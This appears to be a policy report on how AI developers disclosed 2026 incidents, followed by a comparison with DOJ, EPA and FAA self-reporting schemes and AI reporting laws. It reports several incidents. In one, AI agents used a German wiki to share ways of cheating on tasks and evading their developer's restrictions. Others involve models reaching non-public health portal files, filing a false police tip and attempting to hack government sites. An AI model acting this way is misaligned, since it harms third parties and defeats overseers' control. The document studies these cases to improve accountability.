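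The decision to withhold the model is harder to interpret. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls after the summer's incidents. AISI had admitted that its own controls were weak, so a cautious developer might have wanted them fixed before handing over a more capable model. But five weeks earlier, AISI had also published the most damaging account of the previous model. Even if Anthropic had a sound security reason, other evaluators could conclude that they would lose access by publishing bad results, and might publish less. Anthropic could reduce that risk by stating the conditions under which AISI would get its models again.

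On 5 November, METR published two reports on how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this work is separate from METR's investigation of the break-ins. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November, and METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by then.

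The November reports still offer a clue to how METR might treat the incidents. METR concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated how much the company's progress was speeding up, so it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. One of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check. If Anthropic can also redact the report on the break-ins, readers will need to know what kinds of information it removed.

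## Incidents made public by outsiders or reported late to those affected

Several companies learned of the Irregular break-ins at about the same time, which made it risky for any of them to stay silent. But when an agent misbehaves on an obscure website, its developer may be the only party that can work out what happened. In 2026, outside researchers exposed some incidents of this kind before OpenAI said anything about them. In others, OpenAI or Anthropic told the affected party, but nearly three months after the event.

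### The German wiki

Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, into a message board (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). They used it to share ways of cheating on their tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. A group of researchers, including the head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found the posts in late August while searching the internet for traces of stray agents. Counts range from more than 15,000 edits to the roughly 18,000 posts that Muncaster cites.

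About half of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact proves much, because anyone can choose a username or rent a server from Microsoft. The researchers had better evidence in the site's records of visits by OpenAI employees. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

It is less clear when OpenAI knew. Two people told Reuters that company officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers' findings point to an earlier date. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site, and that the researchers concluded staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. In Willison's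 timeline, the heaviest posting began on 16 June and lasted about a week, so such a shutdown would mean OpenAI learned of the agents in June or July.

But Seetharaman and Satter describe the employees' visits as coming after the episode. If so, the visits show only that somebody at OpenAI looked into it later. Both accounts could be right, since engineers can stop a faulty test without telling executives. Something similar happened before the Hugging Face breach, when responders had found the agents' internal message board but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it. OpenAI could clear this up by giving a date, but its public statement did not include one.

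### Was there really no standard?

OpenAI said it had stayed silent partly because it had already shared similar cases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Its other reason was that neither it nor the rest of the AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", including for cases that do not look like traditional security incidents.

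The distinction between the two kinds of incident is reasonable. Hugging Face lost credentials and private code, while the wiki incident mostly took up a moderator's time. An employee who notices strange behaviour in a training run may not know whether it is a research finding or something to report. Still, the behaviour on the wiki was not clearly harmless. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site, which Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, called attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that.

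The lack of a standard would explain uncertainty about a report's format or deadline, but it doesn't explain publishing nothing. OpenAI had written about its models' misbehaviour before without a standard. A company also doesn't need one to tell a website's moderator whose agents are filling the site with posts. The moderator had been deleting the posts by hand since 2 June.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI is also a full signatory to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets reporting deadlines that run from when a developer learns of an incident, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The wiki incident may not have been serious enough to trigger any of these deadlines, but OpenAI did report it. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had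 received the report, but would not give the date it arrived.

The filing date matters a good deal for judging OpenAI. If the company filed the report before 4 September, it thought the episode worth reporting to an authority but told the public nothing. If it filed afterwards, the Reuters article probably prompted the filing.

Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Refusing to answer a direct question is more suspicious than not volunteering information, provided the people handling the letter knew about the wiki by then.

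OpenAI's argument that it had already shared similar cases also has some force, since one more example of a known problem may teach readers little. But The Next Web objected that OpenAI was publishing categories of risk, such as its new Astra model's tendency to sometimes evade oversight, while withholding particular instances. An instance has a place and a date, so other people can look for more.

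Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites within days of the German wiki incident becoming public, and that the original researchers had added ten sites to their report. Reuters' list of sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Much of this has still not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers could not connect most of the sites to any particular company. OpenAI has its agents' logs and could have checked far more easily, but by 10 September it had acknowledged only the German wiki.

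The excuse is weaker now than it was in September. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October three US agencies published voluntary guidance defining a "control incident". The term covers significant actions that an agent takes without being instructed to and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. The wiki posts would probably qualify, because the agents were helping one another get round OpenAI's restrictions.

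### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model did not reach any personal health records. The company found the incident in August, while reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face breach. It notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

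The notice came 84 days after the access. OpenAI has given only the month of its discovery, so the split between the time it didn't know and the time it knew depends on the day in August:

- If OpenAI found the access on 1 August, the incident went undetected for 44 days, and the company then knew for 40 days before it told anyone.
- If it found the access on 31 August, the incident went undetected for 74 days, and the company knew for 10.

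Most of the delay therefore came from the failure to detect the breach. But even the shorter wait is hard to defend, because the Australians could not fix the vulnerability until they knew about it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", so other people could presumably have got in the same way in the meantime.

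Kwon apologised at the hearing and said that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to give notice with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

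That last point is in OpenAI's favour, because the company could probably have kept the breach secret by saying nothing. The notification was against its interest, and is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to report at least some incidents that outsiders had not found.

OpenAI deserves less credit for the email because of its timing. In July OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it realised that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face already knew about that break-in and was looking for the culprit, while Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, suspected nothing and was not told for at least ten days. The email also went out six days after the Reuters article about the wiki. OpenAI may have been about to send it anyway, but the article gave it a new reason to hurry by making it obvious how damaging an undisclosed incident could be.

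Using a public mailbox probably made things worse, because a message there can go unread or reach somebody who does not recognise its importance. The government may have caused some of the later delay, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays in Canberra as well. The public heard about the breaches only in late September, from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who criticised both how late the notice was and how OpenAI had sent it.

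### Anthropic's October reports

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on several kinds of unintended behaviour by its models. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. In another, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted the real one on a US State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

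The table compares these cases with the Medicare breach. The White House said Anthropic found the incidents in "late September", which the table treats as 21–30 September.

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Police tip (Anthropic) | First visa forms (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 18 July | May |
| Discovery | August | 28 September | Late September |
| Notice to those affected | 10 September | 7 October | By 9 October |
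| Time undetected | 44–74 days | 72 days | 113–152 days |
| Time known before notice | 10–40 days | 9 days | At most 18 days |
| Total | 84 days | 81 days | At most 161 days |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government and Anthropic took 81 to tell the police, but Anthropic knew about the tip for only nine of those days. If a rule had required notice on the day of discovery, the police would have heard nine days sooner and the Australian government somewhere between 10 and 40 days sooner. Better monitoring could have led to much earlier notice in both cases.

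Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia's police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was closer to three months, and nearly all of it came before Anthropic had noticed anything. This does not excuse the company's monitoring, which missed for ten weeks that its model had contacted a police department about a killing.

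Nine days is also slower than Anthropic was in July, when it took three days after identifying the incidents to contact the organisations its models had broken into. Even if a false tip is less urgent than a break-in, Anthropic had a good reason to call the police at once, because a detective might have been following it up. A spam filter had caught the tip, but Anthropic probably couldn't have known that before it spoke to the police.

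Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the police announced the incident on the morning of 9 October and that Anthropic's report came out later that day. But the police knew about the tip only because Anthropic had told them, and the company had already said it planned to publish. Its disclosure should therefore count as fully proactive when judging its candour. The police statement also supports Anthropic's account, including the date and the lack of any intrusion into police systems.

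Readers can check much less of the remaining report. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that Anthropic kept most of the affected organisations confidential at their request. One of them was a university whose server had a flaw that let a Claude model run its own commands there. Anthropic rates the October cases as much less serious than the break-ins it reported in July and September. That may be fair for the forms, but running commands on somebody else's server sounds fairly close to a break-in, and we don't have the university's own view.

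On 9 September, Anthropic said it had scanned 481 million records and found no further incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. In late September, it discovered the new cases described in the October report. The earlier scan may not have covered those tests, or it may have passed over the cases because they fell below the severity Anthropic was looking for. Either explanation is compatible with the September statement, but readers could easily have thought that little remained to be found.

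### What other researchers found first

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported two attempted hacks of government websites. In late September it announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had unexpectedly used websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

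It isn't clear whether OpenAI or Transluce went public first that day, but their accounts differed. OpenAI described models that had read publicly available information, and said it had found no evidence of a compromise. Transluce described an attempted attack. The difference is a reason not to treat a developer's list of incidents as complete, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything, since OpenAI may not have known about the attempt.

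The other target was Library and Archives Canada, where Transluce found rudimentary, failed attempts dated 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. Transluce did not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, although the methods resembled activity it had attributed to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. If the agents turn out to be OpenAI's, an outsider will have notified the victim before the developer did.

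Third parties also reported the intrusion into RubyGems, the software repository, before OpenAI acknowledged it. Outsiders can find traces on public websites, but the Medicare files were not public, so no volunteer searching old wikis would have found that breach.

### What OpenAI's targets measure

OpenAI's framework of 16 September, with its targets of six and twelve business days, was supposed to make disclosure less dependent on outsiders. But Fried and Sabin do not specify when the count of days begins. It could begin when an employee flags a case or when OpenAI's reviewers assign it to one of the framework's three tracks. The name of the fastest track, "ready for disclosure", suggests the second. If so, a case could wait weeks to be assigned and still meet its target. Either way, the count does not begin until someone notices the incident. The targets also concern publication, so a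 company could meet them and still leave an affected organisation to learn about an incident from the company's website.

The six reports that OpenAI published with the framework give an idea of how quickly it used to disclose incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI took between 38 and 114 days to publish. The shortest delay was about 27 business days, more than double the longer of the two targets. The dates also help to explain how an incident from October 2025 could appear in a list of behaviour that OpenAI had observed in the last six months. The company seems to have taken roughly seven months to notice that case and almost four more to publish it.

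The targets would therefore be a large improvement for incidents inside OpenAI, but they would have done little in the cases that led to the criticism. The wiki and the Medicare portal belonged to third parties, so both incidents would probably have gone on the slowest track, which has no target. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, which would help in such cases, but it has not committed to doing so.

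OpenAI also decides which cases qualify. If reviewers overrule an employee who thinks an incident should be disclosed, the employee can appeal to senior leadership. That is better than having no appeal, and OpenAI says it favours transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. However, four people told Reuters that investigators who wanted to look more closely at the broader pattern of agent activity had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. If the four are right, an appeal might go to some of the same people who wanted to disclose less.

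### The cases left out

None of the six reports mentioned the Medicare breach. OpenAI had known about it since August and had emailed the Australian government six days before publishing the reports. The omission may have been justified, because publishing early could have exposed the portal to other attackers. But people who read the reports on 16 September learned about models hiding mistakes and uploading files, and had no way to know that the company was withholding news of a breach of a national health insurance system.

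The six reports are a very small part of what OpenAI is examining. The company is using its models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has told more than 100 organisations about incidents that involved its agents. Its review of past tests goes back only to November 2025, which is odd because OpenAI already knows of at least one incident from October.

Readers can't interpret a handful of published cases without knowing how many suspected cases there were and how the company chose among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the review finds 1,000 suspected incidents and OpenAI publishes 20. If it chose the 20 at random, readers could use them to estimate what the other 980 are like. If it chose the worst, the others would be milder. If it chose the easiest to explain, readers would learn little about the others, which could be worse.

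OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether to be named. If one declines, OpenAI publishes a general account of its findings. Victims deserve that choice, but an organisation embarrassed by its weak security is likely to stay anonymous, so the named cases may not be typical. OpenAI could still publish some information without identifying anybody: how many records it has searched, how many suspected incidents people have reviewed, how many of those qualified for disclosure, and why it excluded the rest. AISI published similar figures in August for the 122 tests it had run.

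It remains unconfirmed whether OpenAI has met its targets since 16 September. It has disclosed more incidents, including the visits to US government websites, but those came out of the retrospective review and involved third parties, so the six-day and twelve-day targets may not have applied to them. To check this, an outsider would need to know when an employee flagged each case, which track it went on and when OpenAI published it, all of which OpenAI could list with very little effort.

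### Singapore's request and OpenAI's answer

The Medicare breach worried other governments too. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected organisations as soon as OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a timeline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

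Lehane's reason was that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear from a developer, while others want to know as soon as the developer does. This difference is a problem for a final report, but much less of one for a first warning. A developer can send two sentences on the first day and the analysis a month later, and a government that prefers to wait can leave the first message unanswered.

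The word "confident" is a bigger problem. Nine days earlier, Kwon had told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even with partial information. Lehane may have meant only that the company must be sure something happened, not that it must understand every detail. But OpenAI decides when it is confident, and outsiders cannot see when it first suspected an incident. Under Lehane's wording, the company could repeat its August delay and still call the notice immediate. A deadline running from the first credible suspicion would be harder to stretch, especially if OpenAI had to record that date before it knew how serious the incident was.

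## How other fields reward self-reporting

Readers decide how much credit to give AI developers for candour. Regulators in older fields have had to be more exact, because a company deciding whether to report its own violation wants to know what it would gain. Three American agencies publish their terms for self-reporting. The Justice Department (DOJ) may drop a criminal case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancels most or all of a fine, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes to a different agency, NASA.

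### The Justice Department's price for confessing first

DOJ's present policy dates from 10 March 2026 and covers all corporate crime except antitrust. A law firm's summary, HeplerBroom's *New Comprehensive Justice Department Corporate Enforcement Policy*, lists five conditions that make a self-disclosure voluntary:

1. The company discloses the misconduct in good faith to the appropriate part of DOJ.
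2. DOJ did not already know about it.
3. The company had no existing duty to disclose it to the government.
4. The disclosure comes "prior to an imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation".
5. The company shows that it came forward reasonably promptly after learning of the misconduct.

The third and fourth conditions closely match the distinctions between proactive, reactive and compelled disclosure. A company that discloses because a newspaper is about to print the story is too late, and one that was already required to report gets no credit for doing so. Telling another regulator generally doesn't count either (McCullough, Moss and Moore, 2026, *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity*).

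DOJ sets no fixed deadline for self-reporting. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew et al., 2026) quotes a DOJ official who said in 2023 that most companies disclosing within about six months had been found timely. Albemarle, a chemicals company, disclosed about nine months after obtaining evidence, which DOJ decided was too slow. Under an exception for whistleblowers, if an employee reports misconduct both to the company and to DOJ, the company can still qualify by coming forward as soon as it reasonably can, and within 120 days of the internal report.

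The reward depends on how much of this the company does. Suppose a company made $20 million from bribery, the bottom of its fine range is $100 million, and it must give up the profit in every case. The table combines these invented figures with the reductions in DOJ's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* and Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

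| What the company does | What DOJ does | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a qualifying disclosure, cooperates fully and repairs the problem, with no aggravating circumstances | Declines to prosecute | $20 million |
| Does the same, but its good-faith disclosure falls short of the definition (a "near miss") | Usually agrees not to prosecute, and takes 50–75% off the fine | $45–70 million |
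| Discloses nothing, but cooperates once caught | Decides case by case, and takes at most 50% off the fine | $70 million or more |

This company would save at least $50 million by making a qualifying self-report instead of waiting to be caught. If its report narrowly fails to qualify, it may save nothing, because the smallest reduction for such a report equals the largest reduction for a company that didn't report.

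DOJ also reduces penalties for companies whose help comes late. It did not treat a disclosure by AAR, an aviation services company, as voluntary, because foreign media had already reported irregularities and an independent source had alerted the department. AAR still got 45% off its penalty in 2024 under an earlier version of the policy, the same percentage Albemarle got. AAR had come forward before it knew that the government was aware, and had even recovered deleted documents for the investigators.

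These discounts depend more on how useful a company is to prosecutors than on how honest it is. DOJ's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* explains that self-disclosure lets the department pursue guilty individuals quickly and secure justice for victims. That is a sensible reason to reward a late confession, and it applies to readers of incident reports too. A developer that hands over its logs after a leak hasn't shown that it would have disclosed the incident unprompted, but it may have told the public more than a developer that volunteered a two-paragraph account.

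### The EPA's price for looking

The EPA's Audit Policy covers breaches of environmental law. EPA (2000) revised the policy to give companies 21 days to disclose a violation after discovering it. The clock starts when any officer, employee or agent of the facility has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. There are nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation systematically, through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
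2. It did not find it through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It found and disclosed the violation before the government or a third party was likely to do so.
5. It corrected the violation and repaired any harm, normally within 60 days.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or a wider pattern of violations in the past five.
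8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, present an imminent and substantial danger, or break an existing order or agreement.
9. It cooperates with the EPA.

The EPA divides a civil penalty into an amount for the gravity of the violation and an amount that recovers what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine conditions for self-reporting pays nothing for gravity, and one that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets 75% off that amount. In both cases, the EPA may still collect the savings. Suppose the gravity amount is $1 million and the company saved $200,000. If the EPA collects the savings, the company would pay $200,000 with full relief, $450,000 with partial relief, and $1.2 million if an inspector had caught the violation first.

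The EPA's scheme gives more relief to a company that finds a violation through an audit programme than to one that finds the same violation by chance, even if both disclose it on the same day. The $250,000 difference between full and partial relief rewards companies for looking. It counters the incentive not to search in Dye's model, while DOJ's five conditions do little to counter that incentive.

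The EPA's rule for when the deadline starts is also stricter than OpenAI's promise to alert affected organisations once it is "confident" that an incident has occurred. Under that rule, the deadline would run from when any employee first had good reason to suspect a problem, even if the company's leaders had not heard about it.

### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA started its reporting programme in April 1975. According to *NASA ASRS Reports* by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, the programme followed a 1974 airline crash whose investigation revealed that people in the aviation system were not sharing information. Anyone, including pilots, cabin crew and mechanics, can report a hazard or a mistake, even one that broke no rule and did no damage.

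The FAA can suspend pilots' licenses, so pilots have a reason not to report themselves to it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency therefore had NASA, which cannot punish pilots, receive the reports instead. The FAA expected this to protect anonymity and so bring in more reports.

NASA protects reporters mostly by removing the strip of the form that identifies them. It stamps the strip with the time, sends it back as a receipt, and keeps no copy. Before sharing its findings with the FAA and the public, it also deletes other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. NASA says it has never breached confidentiality.

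The FAA may still learn of the violation from somebody else, such as an air traffic controller. It can then record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four things are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
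- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Confidentiality also doesn't cover reports of crimes and accidents. NASA passes those on with the names attached, so the scheme protects people who report near misses and minor errors but offers very little protection to anyone who has caused a disaster.

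A pilot can file on the ninth day and still keep the FAA's protection, even if the pilot knows that a controller has already complained. DOJ would call that a confession under threat of exposure, but the FAA cares less about the pilot's motive because the report can still explain why the mistake happened. The FAA treats filing as a sign of a "constructive attitude", although a pilot who files only for the waiver may not have one.

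### Why a smaller penalty can deter as well as a larger one

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the economic case for these discounts in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose 100 factories each cause an illegal spill. The regulator can see the spills but not who caused them. It investigates one spill in ten, at a cost of $200,000 each, and imposes a $10 million fine on every culprit it finds. A factory that causes a spill therefore pays $1 million on average.

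Now the regulator offers a $1 million fine to any factory that confesses. Confessing costs no more on average than staying silent, and a cautious company would rather pay $1 million for certain than run a one-in-ten risk of paying $10 million. If 80 factories confess, the regulator can keep the risk at one in ten by investigating two of the other 20 spills.

| | Without self-reporting | With self-reporting |
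|---|---|---|
| Average penalty for a spill | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total fines | 10 × $10 million = $100 million | 80 × $1 million + 2 × $10 million = $100 million |
| Cost of investigations | 10 × $200,000 = $2 million | 2 × $200,000 = $400,000 |

The average penalty hasn't changed, so factories have as much reason as before to prevent spills. The regulator saves $1.6 million. Self-reporting can also let the company or the regulator limit the damage sooner.

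The effect of leniency depends on the size of the discount. Suppose a factory could prevent a spill by spending $600,000 on better valves. If a spill costs it $1 million on average, it would buy the valves. But if the regulator cut the fine to $300,000 for factories that confess, it would save money by skipping the valves, having the spill and confessing. This is the main objection to leniency, and it is a good one, because the discount that brings in the most confessions may also cause more violations.

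On this reasoning, the EPA's full relief looks too generous. A company that reports pays back what it saved and ends up no worse off than if it had obeyed the law. If it could also choose when to report, it could keep the savings until an inspector was on the way and then confess. The deadline and the requirement of independent discovery are meant to stop this, as is DOJ's rule about an imminent threat. The example also leaves out a justification for full relief, because each factory in it knew about its own spill. A real company may have to pay for an audit to find its violations, and it has little reason to do that if it will be fined for what it finds.

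The discount must also be large enough to make confessing a better choice than staying silent. In the bribery example, the company pays $20 million if it confesses and at least $70 million if DOJ catches it. Considering only those payments, confessing is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above about 29%, or 20/70. Andrews and colleagues list other drawbacks of coming forward, including legal fees, disruption, bad publicity and lawsuits, which raise that threshold. They report that some companies investigate, fix the problem quietly and wait, since DOJ may never find out and will still reward cooperation if it does.

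### Whether the schemes work

EHS Daily Advisor reports that, by the EPA's own count, nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures under the agency's scheme between 1995 and 2020. In that time the EPA refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. In one of those cases a release forced an evacuation, and in another an employee died.

So few refusals could mean that the EPA is lenient or that companies rarely confess to anything serious. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) supports the second explanation. It found that the typical disclosed violation was minor, and often involved paperwork rather than pollution, as one would expect when companies choose what to confess. The scheme can still be useful, but the number of confessions is a poor measure of how much serious misconduct it reveals.

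In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a discount is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be caught. The discount seems to work alongside inspection and probably could not replace it.

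Some evidence suggests that companies that self-report also improve their conduct. Toffel and Short reported in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that facilities which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less, which appears to have been justified. But participation was voluntary, so the companies that took part may already have been planning to improve, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

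Evidence on deterrence comes from antitrust. DOJ substantially revised its leniency program in 1993, and the program gives full leniency only to the first cartel member to confess. Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that the number of cartels discovered rose around the time of the revision and then fell below its earlier level. The rise suggests better detection and the later fall suggests that fewer cartels formed, although nobody can count undiscovered cartels. The program's approach may not work as well for a company acting alone, which has no partner who might confess first.

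In aviation, NASA has received more than a million reports, and AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the penalty waiver. The reward clearly affects how many people report. The number of accidents the reports prevented is much harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The number of reports also doesn't show how often mistakes happen, because it rises when pilots worry more about penalties.

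### Two AI incidents under the EPA's conditions

The break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026 and those that Google confirmed in September are useful to compare because both came from the same contractor's faulty tests. The table applies the EPA's nine conditions to them as an illustration. Neither case falls under the Audit Policy, and the table treats publication as if it were disclosure to the agency.

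| Condition | Anthropic, 30 July | Google, 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | Arguable: it searched its logs, but only after OpenAI's disclosure | Probably not: the contractor apparently told it |
| No legally required monitoring | Met, as far as is known | Met, as far as is known |
| Disclosure within 21 days | Met, after six days | Not met, after about seven weeks |
| Ahead of outsiders | Met: the victims it had reached had not noticed | Not met: a newspaper had the story |
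| Correction within 60 days | Probably met: it stopped its tests and contacted the victims | Probably met: it told the victims, and the contractor reportedly cut off internet access |
| Prevention | Probably met: it tightened its controls | Unclear |
| No repeat violation | Met, as far as is known | Met, as far as is known |
| No serious harm | Probably met | Probably met, on Google's word |
| Cooperation | Unclear without an authority to cooperate with | Unclear for the same reason |

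Anthropic would probably get full relief, or 75% if the EPA decided that a single search prompted by a competitor's trouble was not systematic. Google's public statement would get no relief because it missed the deadline and did not meet the independence requirement. Google also told federal authorities, but has not said when. If it did so within 21 days of learning about the break-ins in late July, or by about 20 August, that notice might have qualified for partial relief.

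The EPA and DOJ reward a company for telling the authority that can act on the information, whether or not it tells the public. Google could therefore get most of the available credit by promptly notifying a regulator, even if the public still knew nothing. This is the largest difference between using these schemes and judging how much to trust an AI developer's publications.

Anthropic's fourth break-in would need its own assessment, because relief covers only the violations a company has disclosed. Anthropic disclosed this one publicly on 9 September, so it would have met the deadline only if it had found the overlooked records on or after 19 August. It has said only that it found them in August. Under a scheme with a deadline, both companies would have had to record these dates at the time, and those records might be as valuable as the deadline itself.

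The analogy also fails because AI developers face no agreed penalty to which the EPA's percentage reductions could apply. A factory knows roughly what it will be fined if an inspector finds a spill. Neither Google, which decided to stay silent, nor Anthropic, which disclosed, had a known fine of this kind to consider. No one regularly inspects developers' test records either, so the chance of being caught, on which the economic argument depends, is unknown, and probably low for incidents that leave no public trace. A discount for self-reporting would therefore do little until there were agreed penalties and regular inspections.

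Aviation comes closer in one way, since pilots can report a near miss without anyone having to decide whether it broke a law. NASA (2021) has considered how its reporting model might work in other fields, such as cybersecurity. But a pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Even with every name removed, a report that a model had uploaded malicious software during a security test could be narrowed down to very few companies. A neutral body could still collect such reports in confidence and warn other developers, but it could not promise the reporting company the anonymity that persuades pilots to report.

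## Laws that compel AI developers to disclose

Regulators who offer leniency to polluters and pilots already have penalties they can reduce. AI developers came under comparable laws only recently. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have rules that require the largest developers to document their models' risks and report serious incidents to an authority, although the New York and Illinois rules do not take effect until January 2027.

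The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 tested the two sets of rules already in force, California's and the EU's. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, and that OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

### What each law requires

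California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The full text, which a database of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to:

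- publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of third-party evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
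- report any "critical safety incident" to the same office.

Smaller developers above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but their transparency reports need to include only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

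New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of these definitions and duties. The EU's AI Act instead applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the main duties as evaluating models, reducing their risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and regulators presume that a company which follows the code complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign the code still has to report serious incidents.

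| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Published | Framework and transparency reports | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Little about risk, since the full model report goes to the regulator |
| Sent to an authority in confidence | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The same | The same | Model reports and incident reports |
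| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
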